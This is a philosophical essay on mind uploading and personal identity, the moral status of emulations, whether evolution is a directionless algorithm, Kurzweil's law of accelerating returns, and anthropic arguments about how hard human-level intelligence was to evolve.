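- **Destructive uploading.** Technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the data into a computer model.
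- **Gradual uploading.** Tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and take their places one by one.
- **Non-destructive uploading.** A scanner records the living brain in enough detail and leaves it unharmed. No existing scanner comes close.

Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of matter and energy that persists while the matter changes, like the shape of water rushing past rocks in a stream. Bodies do replace most of their molecules over time, so staying the same person for decades doesn't depend on keeping the same atoms. This supports the claim that a person can survive a gradual change of material, but it does not show that they could survive as a copy built somewhere else.

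### The duplication problem

Suppose that technicians upload Dave without harming him. BioDave walks out of the clinic and DigiDave wakes up in the computer. If a person is simply a pattern, both of them are Dave, and so they are one person. But BioDave may have toothache that evening while DigiDave feels fine, and one person cannot both have toothache and not have it. It seems more natural to say that Dave is BioDave, who keeps the house and the marriage, and that DigiDave is a copy. Chalmers turns this into an argument against destructive uploading:

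1. In non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original brain survives, he is not Dave when technicians destroy it.
3. So Dave does not survive destructive uploading.

Some philosophers reject the second step and say that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely. DigiDave would then be Dave only if the original were no longer alive. If a technician forgot to destroy the original body, DigiDave would not be Dave, even though nothing in the computer had changed.

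Derek Parfit offered another answer. In his example, surgeons put the two halves of one brain into separate bodies. He argued that the original person is not identical to either patient, but stands to both in the relation that matters for survival. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply. With it, the optimist can say that uploading preserves what matters in survival, but must give up Kurzweil's simpler claim that the upload is the original person.

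In *Software Immortals* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot uses the duplication problem to argue that hopes of living forever as software raise the same long-standing difficulties over identity as religious accounts of resurrection. She also argues that people may find these hopes convincing because they want to escape death. That motive does not show that uploading would fail. The identity problem is more serious because better technology would not remove it, since more accurate scanning would only make the duplicates more alike.

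In *The Metaphysics of Uploading* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider ask what kind of thing a person would have to be to survive uploading. Ordinary objects follow a continuous path through space and time. A brain in a clinic in London does not travel to a computer in Tokyo when someone sends a file there. If people are ordinary objects, the upload is a new individual even if the original is gone and there is no other copy. A supporter of the pattern view can answer that symphonies and programs exist in many places at once. But if a person is like a symphony, destroying one copy while another continues is no loss, which few people about to be scanned would accept.

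### Does going slowly help?

Gradual uploading seems safer. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month for 100 months, while Dave stays conscious throughout. If he survives each operation, he survives them all. Anyone who denies this has to say that some small replacement kills him, or that he survives to a smaller and smaller degree. Chalmers then shortens the process from years to hours, then to seconds. If no particular speed separates survival from death, Dave should survive instant replacement too.

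A pessimist who is convinced that instant replacement kills Dave can apply the same reasoning in reverse, concluding that replacement over a few seconds kills him too, and then replacement over a few hours. Dave therefore probably survives either all of these replacements or none of them, unless the intermediate stages themselves preserve him.

Replacing the neurons gradually also makes the possibility of a duplicate less obvious without removing it. If the surgeons stored every neuron they took out and later reassembled them into a working brain, there would again be two candidates for being Dave. Philosophers have long raised the same puzzle about a ship whose owner replaces every plank while someone else builds a ship from the old ones.

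Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 54 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation dies, and about 27 per cent towards the view that the person survives.

### The moral status of emulations

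If substrate neutrality about consciousness is true, an accurate emulation of a person could be in pain, bored or hopeful. On most ethical views, that is enough to make its treatment matter, whether or not it is the same person as the original. Speed would make mistakes worse, because an emulation left in distress for ten hours at a thousand times normal speed would experience more than a year of it. Emulated mice would raise the same concerns as living ones.

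If substrate neutrality about consciousness is false, an emulation on the wrong material would experience nothing, and deleting it could not hurt it. Some philosophers think that having goals, or being able to reason about them, gives a being moral status even without experience, so the emulation might still matter morally. But destructive uploading onto such material would end a conscious life, even if the emulation told the person's family that all was well.

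Nobody now knows which of these is true, and asking an emulation would not settle it, because a perfect copy would say it was conscious whether or not it was. Chalmers expects that if our friends and relatives had part-silicon brains, we would soon stop doubting that they were conscious. He is probably right about how we would react, but they would behave the same way even if they were not conscious.

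Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a machine learning conference, imagine having to choose whether a single socket powers an AI that begs for its life or a premature baby's incubator. They would unplug the AI, because they hold that only a living body can have experiences. Substrate neutrality about consciousness is a debatable hypothesis, as they say, but so is their alternative, that experience is the basic stuff of reality. Someone unsure about both could still save the baby, because its capacity for experience is much less doubtful. They would need to be confident that the AI feels nothing only if they were unplugging it when nobody else needed the power.

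Sandberg proposed a cautious rule for research in 2014: assume that an emulation may have whatever mental properties the original animal had, and treat it accordingly. If people ran billions of emulations, following the rule could divert resources that people and animals need to protecting machines that feel nothing. The rule is much easier to follow in a laboratory, where researchers could switch off the signals that would cause pain in a living animal, unless they were studying pain.

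## Is evolution an algorithm, and does it lead towards greater intelligence?

The evolutionary argument for AI starts from the claim, defended by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a mindless procedure has already produced human intelligence. Writers on the singularity often add a second claim, defended by Kurzweil, that evolution speeds up over time and leads towards greater intelligence. Dennett is largely right about natural selection, but Kurzweil's claim does not follow from Dennett's.

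### Dennett's three marks

Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, argues that Darwin discovered the power of an algorithm, or rather of a large family of related algorithms, before anyone had the vocabulary to say so. He gives algorithms three marks:

- **Substrate neutrality.** Long division works in pencil, ink or skywriting. Any material will do if it lets someone follow the steps exactly.
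- **Mindless steps.** Each step is simple enough for a "dutiful idiot" or a simple machine, however brilliant the result.
- **Guaranteed results.** An algorithm always does whatever it does, provided that nothing goes wrong in carrying it out.

The second mark offended some of Darwin's early critics. In *Evolution as Algorithm*, a short paper from the same year, Dennett quotes an anonymous reviewer who complained in 1867 that, on Darwin's theory, one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how. Dennett thinks the reviewer described the theory exactly.

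The third mark is harder to reconcile with evolution, which depends so much on chance. Dennett answers by comparing two knockout tournaments. If 1,024 people toss coins against one another, someone is certain to win ten times in a row, but nobody can predict who, and the winner is no more likely than anyone else to win the next toss. In a tennis tournament the better player usually wins each match, but the best player may sprain an ankle and lose. Natural selection is more like the tennis tournament. Dennett says that such algorithms are "guaranteed to tend" towards a result, which is weaker than being guaranteed to reach it.

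Darwin's argument had a logical part and an empirical part. The logical part is that if organisms vary, pass on their variations and compete to survive, useful variations will tend to spread. The Scottish naturalist Patrick Matthew had published this principle in 1831, in an appendix to a book on timber for ships, and later wrote that it had seemed self-evident to him. The empirical part is that living things do vary, inherit and compete in this way, and Darwin spent most of *On the Origin of Species* on evidence for it.

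Dennett concedes that people could treat any process as an algorithm, even waves sorting sand on a beach by size, so calling evolution an algorithm is not very informative by itself. His more substantial claim is that the algorithm is the best explanation for the antelope's speed and the eagle's wing, and that this explanation needs no designer and can leave out most of the chemistry. For example, biologists could explain a great deal by natural selection before anyone knew that genes were made of DNA.

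### How selection changes a population

Suppose that carriers of some variant leave 5 per cent more offspring than everyone else. Let p be the share of the population that carries the variant, w the carriers' fitness (1.05, if everyone else's is 1) and w̄ the average fitness of the whole population. The share in the next generation is

p′ = p·w/w̄, where w̄ = 1.05p + (1 − p)

If 1 per cent of the population carries the variant at first, the mean fitness w̄ is 1.0005, and the variant's share rises to 0.0105/1.0005, or about 1.049 per cent, in the next generation. Repeating the calculation gives the share in each later generation.

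| Generation | Share carrying the variant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 10.4% |
| 100 | 57.1% |
| 150 | 93.8% |
| 189 | 99.0% |

A quicker way to find the last row is to use the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. To go from 1:99 to 99:1, the ratio must grow 9,801-fold, which takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.05, or about 188.4 generations. A span of 189 generations lasts 63 hours for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes and roughly 5,000 years for people.

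The rule clearly has the first two marks, because it does not depend on what the variant is made of and a clerk who knew no biology could apply it. The result is also certain, but only because the formula assumes a population so large that chance averages out.

Selection reliably spreads useful variants that are already common, but most new ones are lost by chance. A new mutation with a 5 per cent advantage starts with a single carrier, which leaves 1.05 offspring on average. With the usual random variation in family size, there is a 35 per cent chance that the carrier leaves none, and the mutation's risk of extinction rises to about 91 per cent over the following generations. The same mutation would have to arise independently 24 times to have a 90 per cent chance of taking hold.

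### What selection can reach in the time available

Dennett says most disputes about Darwinism are about how much selection could do in the time it has had. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant turned this into a mathematical question in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, an organism follows a rule r that assigns an action, +1 or −1, to each set of conditions x. An ideal rule f assigns the best action. The organism's performance is the average of f(x)·r(x), which is 1 if it always acts correctly and −1 if it never does.

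In each generation, the procedure tests a limited number of mutants of the current rule on a limited number of cases. It keeps a mutant that does noticeably better than the current rule or, if there is none, one that does about as well. A class of ideal rules is *evolvable* if this procedure gets close to perfect performance from any starting point and the numbers of generations, mutants and cases it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

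For example, suppose a cell should switch on a gene only when substances A and B are both present, and each substance is present half the time, independently of the others. A cell that responds to A alone is wrong a quarter of the time, so it scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A mutant that requires both A and C also scores 0.5, but one that requires both A and B scores 1, and the procedure keeps it. Valiant proved that rules of this kind are evolvable under these conditions, however many substances there are.

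Now suppose that the cell should switch the gene on only when an odd number of ten particular substances, out of a hundred, are present. Any odd-or-even rule that uses the wrong set of substances is correct exactly half the time, so it scores 0, even if nine of its ten substances are right. No mutant is better than any other until one has the right set, and there are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten. Valiant proved that rules of this kind are not evolvable.

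In 2003 the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues had already found something similar in an experiment with short computer programs. The programs copied themselves with random errors, and the researchers gave extra running time to those that performed logical operations. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In 50 more populations the researchers rewarded only the hardest operation, and it never evolved. Selection can build something complicated if partial solutions are already useful, but is very unlikely to otherwise.

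*Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) connected selection with *multiplicative weights*, an algorithm that computer scientists already used for learning. An investor using this method might divide her money among 100 advisers. Each day she multiplies each adviser's share by a factor that depends on how well that adviser did, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. This update has the same form as the equation for selection, p′ = p·w/w̄. If advisers score between 0 and 1 each day, a well-chosen factor guarantees that the investor's average score over 10,000 days is no more than about 0.043 below the best single adviser's, even if an enemy sets the scores.

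Chastain and colleagues showed that when selection is weak and organisms reproduce sexually, the standard equations of population genetics describe a game whose players use the multiplicative weights method. The players correspond to genes, their options to gene variants, and their shared payoff to the organism's fitness. This gives "algorithm" a precise meaning for an idealised population. But the method only shifts weight among existing options. New options come from mutation, which the result does not cover.

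### Orr on blending inheritance

The geneticist H. Allen Orr objected that whether selection works depends on its material. Dennett (1996) quotes his example and replies to it in *One Fan's Pratfalls*. Many biologists in the nineteenth century thought that the parents' hereditary material blended in their offspring like two colours of paint. If it did, and each generation mated with ordinary partners, a new variant's 5 per cent advantage would fall to 2.5 per cent in the carrier's children, 1.25 per cent in the grandchildren and about 0.005 per cent after ten generations. Orr argued that evolution works because genes pass from parent to child intact.

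Dennett replies that blending fails because of the code, not the material. A programmer could write both kinds of inheritance for the same computer, and blending would do badly there too. Gregor Mendel worked out how traits pass from parents to offspring without knowing what genes were made of. The reply succeeds, but Orr's example is a useful reminder of how much the first mark assumes. Selection can run on any material that copies variants accurately enough, but many materials do not copy anything.

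### Gould on the rest of evolution

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accepted that natural selection is algorithmic, but argued in *Darwinian Fundamentalism* (Gould, 1997) that evolution as a whole is not, because it has other causes. Many changes in DNA spread by luck because they make no difference to survival, as the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed. Insects and vertebrates still build their bodies with many of the same genes after more than 500 million years of separate evolution, which limits the changes that selection can make. The dinosaurs died out because an asteroid struck the Earth, not because mammals outcompeted them.

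In letters to the New York Review of Books that August, Dennett denied holding the view that Gould attacked. He had said that adaptationist *thinking* plays a part in analysing every biological event, and he accepted that a comet or another catastrophe might be the main cause of a particular event. Gould answered that Dennett had not responded to his criticism of the word "algorithmic".

Gould is right that selection does not explain everything in the history of life, but the other causes he cites are no more intelligent than selection, and he calls them equally "directionless". A program can imitate chance changes in DNA by choosing at random which variants to copy. An asteroid impact is better described as an outside event that interrupts the procedure than as one of its steps. Gould and Dennett disagree about how much selection did, but they agree that no cause had foresight, and the evolutionary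 argument for AI depends only on that agreed point.

Biologists on both sides also agree that selection produced complex organs. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed Dennett's book for the New York Review of Books in 1995, thought that Gould's attacks on far-fetched stories about adaptation had done some good. His example of such a story was that flamingos are pink as camouflage against the sunset. But he thought it no more plausible that feathers or eyes are accidental by-products than that a German fitter had connected the gyroscope in a V2 rocket by mistake.

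### Fodor on what selection is for

Fodor made a more radical objection in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (London Review of Books, 2007). He points out that a breeder can say which trait she is breeding for because she has a mind, whereas natural selection has none. Polar bears, for example, are white and match their surroundings. Fodor asks what could make it true that selection favoured one of these traits and not the other if the two always occur together. He concludes that the theory may have no coherent notion of "selection for" a trait.

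In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) describes Fodor's argument as a dilemma. Either some agent consciously chooses the trait, or there must be laws about which traits make organisms fitter. Fodor denies that there is such an agent and doubts that there are such laws.

Most replies appeal to causes. In a letter to the magazine, the philosopher Tim Lewens cites Sober's earlier account, on which there is selection *for* a trait only if having it causes success in surviving and reproducing. If researchers dyed some bears green and those bears did just as well, that would suggest selection had favoured warm fur and whiteness had merely come with it. The test would not separate being white from being camouflaged, but Lewens sees no need to, since white fur is what camouflages the bears. The biologist Jerry Coyne and the philosopher Philip Kitcher add that if all the paler bears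 happened to be born on Thursdays, nobody would think selection had favoured Thursday births.

These replies are convincing. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) answers the longer version of the argument, which Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini published in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Two traits can always occur together even though only one affects survival, just as two people can always arrive together even though only one is driving.

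Fodor also describes a breeding experiment in which researchers selected silver foxes for tameness over about thirty generations. The foxes developed floppy ears and short, curly tails, which nobody had selected for. Human intelligence could conceivably have arisen in the same way, as a by-product. That would change the explanation of why people are intelligent, but a mindless process would still have produced their intelligence. The selection rule would also be unaffected, because it includes only the fitness of each variant, not the trait that fitness comes from.

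### Programs that evolve programs

Engineers have used variation and selection on computers for decades, and recent systems combine them with language models. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score programs automatically.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs that scored well.
3. A language model reads them and proposes changes.
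4. The computer runs each new program and scores it.
5. The promising ones join the collection, and the loop repeats.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

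The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI described in the same month, applies the idea to itself. It uses a language model to write software and to edit its own code. It keeps many earlier versions, including mediocre ones, because a later success may descend from one of them. After 80 rounds it could solve 50 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent. The language model did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the code around it.

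Both systems confirm that variation and selection work without DNA. They are weaker evidence that *blind* variation is enough, because a language model trained on human work generates the changes. Lenski's programs, which changed only at random, are better evidence for that. Dennett distinguishes a *crane*, a mechanism that speeds up selection and is itself a product of selection, from a *skyhook*, which would be a mind or purpose that was there from the start. Maynard Smith's examples of cranes are sex, which combines variants from two parents, and learning, which lets an animal improve within its lifetime. A language model could count as another, since the people whose writing it was trained on are products of evolution.

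### Kurzweil's law and its ancestors

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a claim about the overall course of evolution. Steinhart (2012), in *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind*, quotes a version from 1999: "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up." Kurzweil means that the intervals between important events get shorter. He divides history into six epochs, according to where information is stored and processed. The first four are physics and chemistry, life with its DNA, brains, and technology. In the fifth, which begins with the singularity, technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe.

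The idea that the universe develops towards greater intelligence is much older than computers. Steinhart traces it through the followers of Hegel and the American philosopher Charles Peirce to the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed in 1986 that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and, once it has, will never die out. Several of these thinkers did not regard evolution as mindless. Teilhard believed that it was converging on a final point that drew it onwards, so he held something like Kurzweil's view that evolution leads towards greater intelligence, but not Dennett's view that it is a mindless algorithm.

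The American historian Henry Adams came closest to Kurzweil's reasoning. In a 1909 essay, he proposed that the length of each phase of human thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one. He gave the "mechanical" phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An "electric" phase of about 17 years would follow, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. He calculated that if the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, thought would reach its limit in about 2025, but both dates have now passed.

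Adams's failure shows how easily someone can fit an impressive curve to a few periods of history, though it does not refute Kurzweil, who uses different data. Steinhart notes that if the singularity does not arrive as predicted, sceptics will be entitled to dismiss the law as pseudo-science. He also suggests, to be provocative, that a believer might reply that our universe may be too primitive for a singularity, and that it will happen in one of the better universes that follow, but a law that could survive any failure in this way would be no use for forecasting.

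### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line.

Critics such as the biologist PZ Myers reply that the choice of milestones produces the line. Suppose someone picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps are 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million and so on, each a tenth of the one before. On Kurzweil's kind of chart, these points form a straight line that seems to end at the present day, whatever the events were. A scholar who chose events the same way in 1600 would have found history accelerating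 towards 1600.

People tend to choose in roughly this way because they know and care more about recent events. They may count the telephone, the computer and the personal computer as three milestones but treat the evolution of fish as one. Kurzweil replies that he combined fifteen lists from different sources, including encyclopaedias and museums, and that they all show the trend. But all fifteen come from people who live in the present, so they could share the same bias. Theodore Modis, the physicist who gathered the lists, fitted an S-shaped curve to them and concluded that the pace of change would soon begin to fall.

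The lists also tend to follow only the branch of the tree of life that leads to humans. Eden mentions the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, whose milestones include vertebrates, amphibians, mammals, primates and *Homo sapiens*. A history of beetles or mushrooms would have other milestones, and there is no reason to expect them to cluster near the year 2000.

The physicist Eric Chaisson avoids hand-picked events by measuring the power that flows through each kilogram of a system, which is about 0.0002 watts for the Sun and about 15 watts for a human brain. According to Eden, Chaisson accepts that evolution accelerates and that something beyond human minds may come next, but sees no reason why this step would matter more than earlier ones. A physical measure is better than a list of milestones, but this one does not measure intelligence. An old 60-watt light bulb that weighs 30 grams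 uses 2,000 watts per kilogram, more than a hundred times as much as a brain.

### Why the algorithm has no direction

Selection can reduce intelligence by the same rule that increases it. Suppose a variant makes animals better at solving problems, which raises their fitness by 3 per cent, but feeding the larger brain lowers it by 5 per cent. The variant's relative fitness is then 0.98. If half the population carries it at the start, that share falls to 1 per cent in 228 generations. Every step is mindless, and the procedure would work on any material that copied the variants. All three of Dennett's marks are present and the population becomes less intelligent, so Kurzweil's law does not follow from Dennett's premise.

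Dennett himself says that perhaps the most common misunderstanding of Darwinism is the idea that evolution is a procedure for producing human beings. A knockout tournament is certain to have a winner, but the winner would be foolish to think that it had to be him. In the same way, evolution can be an algorithm that produced us without being an algorithm *for* producing us.

In *The Pattern of Life's History* (1995), Gould denies that there is progress in evolution, although the most complex living things today are more complex than those of three billion years ago. He says that much of the change is towards simpler forms. Tapeworms, for instance, have lost their guts. He attributes the apparent trend towards complexity to chance. Life began close to the simplest form that can survive, so it had little room to become simpler. Suppose that a lineage's complexity is equally likely to rise or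 fall by one unit at each step, except that it cannot go below that minimum. After 10,000 steps, lineages will on average be about 80 units above the minimum, although nothing has favoured complexity.

Growth of this kind also slows down. The average takes four times as long, 40,000 steps, to double to about 160 units. Chance alone could therefore explain why the most complex organisms have become more complex, but not why the process should accelerate. Chance probably does not fully explain intelligence, because selection has favoured larger brains in some lineages, including ours. But that selection depended on how those animals lived, and in other lineages the disadvantages of a larger brain have outweighed its benefits.

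Kurzweil could make a better argument from cranes. Sex, learning and language each made further change faster, and Maynard Smith agreed with Dennett that evolution has been a succession of cranes building cranes. This explains how evolution could accelerate without a guiding purpose. It does not make acceleration a law, because selection cannot favour a crane for what it will make possible later. Sex must have spread, or at least survived, because it benefited the organisms that had it at the time. Once language existed, ideas could spread and change much faster than genes, but the selection rule did not require language to appear and does not specify when the next crane will appear.

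## Does evolution's success show that engineers can build intelligence?

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, but it doesn't immediately follow that engineers can do the same. Evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky, or it may have had resources that engineers lack. Chalmers's short version of the argument leaves both possibilities inside a single premise. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, spell the argument out:

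1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably produce it before long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

Shulman and Bostrom call intelligence *not hard* for evolution if it develops on most planets with life through a smooth series of small improvements, and *hard* if evolution needs extraordinary luck to produce it, perhaps succeeding on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. They grant that engineers will soon solve any problem that is not extremely difficult. The doubtful claims are that intelligence was not hard for evolution and that engineers can do whatever evolution could.

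### What our own existence shows

Anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This creates an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because evidence comes only from places where observers exist. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners will hear only about winning tickets, whatever the odds of winning were.

Suppose that there are 10¹² suitable planets, and that the chance of intelligence evolving on each is either 0.5 or 10⁻⁹.

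| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per planet | 0.5 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Expected number of civilisations | 500 billion | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one civilisation | Almost exactly 1 | Almost exactly 1 |
| Civilisations that find intelligence evolved on their planet | All | All |

Philosophers disagree about what a civilisation should infer from its own existence. According to the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, observers should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that class lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether intelligence evolves easily or only rarely, so finding ourselves on such a planet tells us almost nothing about how easily it evolves.

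Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers like us exist. The easy case contains 500 million times as many civilisations as the hard one, so someone who began with even odds should favour the easy case by 500 million to 1.

The two rules disagree only if there are many planets. If Earth were the only one, almost certainly no observers would evolve in the hard case, so the existence of any observers would favour the easy case by the same 5 × 10⁸ to 1 under either rule. Self-samplers can learn less from having evolved if the universe is larger.

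Both rules have problems. Suppose that in the hard case intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Self-indication then implies that we should dismiss the hard case even if biologists found evidence favouring it by a trillion trillion to one. It also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain of it. Self-sampling avoids these results, but its conclusions can depend on who belongs in the reference class, and there is no agreed way to decide that.

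Self-indication does not favour the very easiest case either. People appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and they see no sign of alien neighbours. Few civilisations would be in that position if intelligence usually evolved quickly. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest the rule might favour a middling difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes billions of years to evolve but appears fairly reliably.

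### Octopuses, crows and elephants

People who accept the self-sampling assumption can still learn from abilities that evolved outside our ancestry, because observers could exist without those abilities. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth then makes the higher figure a hundred times as likely as the lower one.

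Other animals provide this kind of evidence about intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

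Biologists call such independent development *convergent evolution*. Several lineages on one planet got from a worm's nervous system to complex learning, so that step probably didn't take astronomical luck. But evolution could still have needed such luck in three places.

One is in the starting point these animals share. They all inherited neurons, which evolved only once according to Shulman and Bostrom, and they may have inherited something less visible too. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that a shared ancestor already had. This shared inheritance matters less for AI than for biology, because artificial neurons have worked very well despite being much simpler than real ones. Whatever made neurons hard to evolve has not stopped programmers.

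Octopus or crow intelligence might also be a dead end that evolution could not have extended to the human level, just as a chess program can beat every human player without being a step towards general intelligence. The lack of any other living species with human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that the final step to that level took luck, because the first species to spread across a planet with advanced tools may prevent others from developing. Most civilisations would then be alone on their planet even if that step were easy.

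### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the time at which humans appeared is evidence that intelligence is rare. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. Carter saw no reason why the average time intelligence takes to evolve should be close to a star's lifetime. If the average were much shorter, humans should have appeared while the Earth was young. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to produce it late. He concluded that the average is much longer than a star's lifetime.

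In Carter's model, evolution must complete one or more *hard steps* in sequence, each of which takes longer on average than the planet's habitable period, *T*. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Of the planets where evolution completes them all within *T*, the share where it has done so by time *t* is therefore (t/T)ⁿ, and the average time left over is T/(n + 1).

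Later estimates give the Earth only about another billion habitable years, which puts our arrival roughly 80 per cent of the way through a period of 5.5 billion years. The formula then gives these results:

| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth did | Average time left over (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.75 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.10 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.26 |
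| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.05 |

The Earth's history is compatible with a handful of hard steps but not with a hundred. Carter first proposed one or two and raised the number to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Shulman and Bostrom add that probably at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

The timing limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with five combination locks that take, on average, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open by trial and error. Suppose we hear only from people who opened all five within an hour. The two easy locks will have taken them about as long as usual. The three hard locks will each have taken about a quarter of an hour on average, because nobody who was slower at them finished in time. Even if one of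 the hard locks normally took a million years, these people would still have opened it in about a quarter of an hour on average. We therefore couldn't tell from the dates whether a single step had almost no chance of success.

### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these events average 0.84 billion years and are fairly even, as the model predicts. But the main reason to think these events were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that.

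An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have happened at other times without leaving evidence that survives today. Plants and algae owe their chloroplasts to an ancestor that took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely regarded this as a unique event until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired something similar from a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know about them.

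An event may also prevent its own repetition. The first organisms to release oxygen could have outcompeted any others still evolving the ability. The oxygen then destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Modern humans may also have driven Neanderthals to extinction, although researchers dispute this.

Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to changes in the environment. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The atmosphere did not reliably reach these levels until about 400 million years ago, so technological life was impossible for the first 91 per cent of Earth's history. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that could have caused such a long delay.

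They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely in the time available. Some models suggest that oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved, but nobody knows whether the Earth changed quickly or slowly compared with other planets.

This dispute matters less to a forecast of AI than to a search for aliens. Engineers do not have to recreate the origin of life, complex cells or an oxygen-rich atmosphere, so it does not matter to them how improbable those steps were. A hard step would count against the evolutionary argument only if it lay in the design of brains. Convergent evolution makes such a step unlikely between worms and crows, and the dates leave room for few between crows and people. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-indication strongly supports the claim that intelligence was not hard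 to evolve, and that self-sampling supports it moderately at best. That seems right, since one very improbable step between crows and people would fit all the evidence from biology.

### From evolution to engineering

Even if intelligence was easy for evolution, it might not be easy for people. Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before the first aeroplane. The comparison is encouraging because engineers have since built aircraft much faster than any bird. However, they have built none that feeds itself, heals its wounds and reproduces. Evolution's success shows that a design for intelligence exists, but we need an independent reason to think that engineers will find one.

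Shulman and Bostrom consider a version of the argument that relies less on engineers' ingenuity. Engineers could run variation and selection on computers until they had repeated as much of the evolutionary process as is needed to produce intelligence. Whether this is feasible depends on how much computation it would take.

Their estimate starts from the 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and allowing for other animals raises this to 10²⁵. Simulating a neuron for one second takes between 1 operation, in a model that lumps neurons together, and about 10¹⁰ in a very detailed one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life:

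10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (1 to 10¹⁰) = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give the lower end as 10³¹ operations per second, but their figures multiply to 10³⁴. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a year-long run would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

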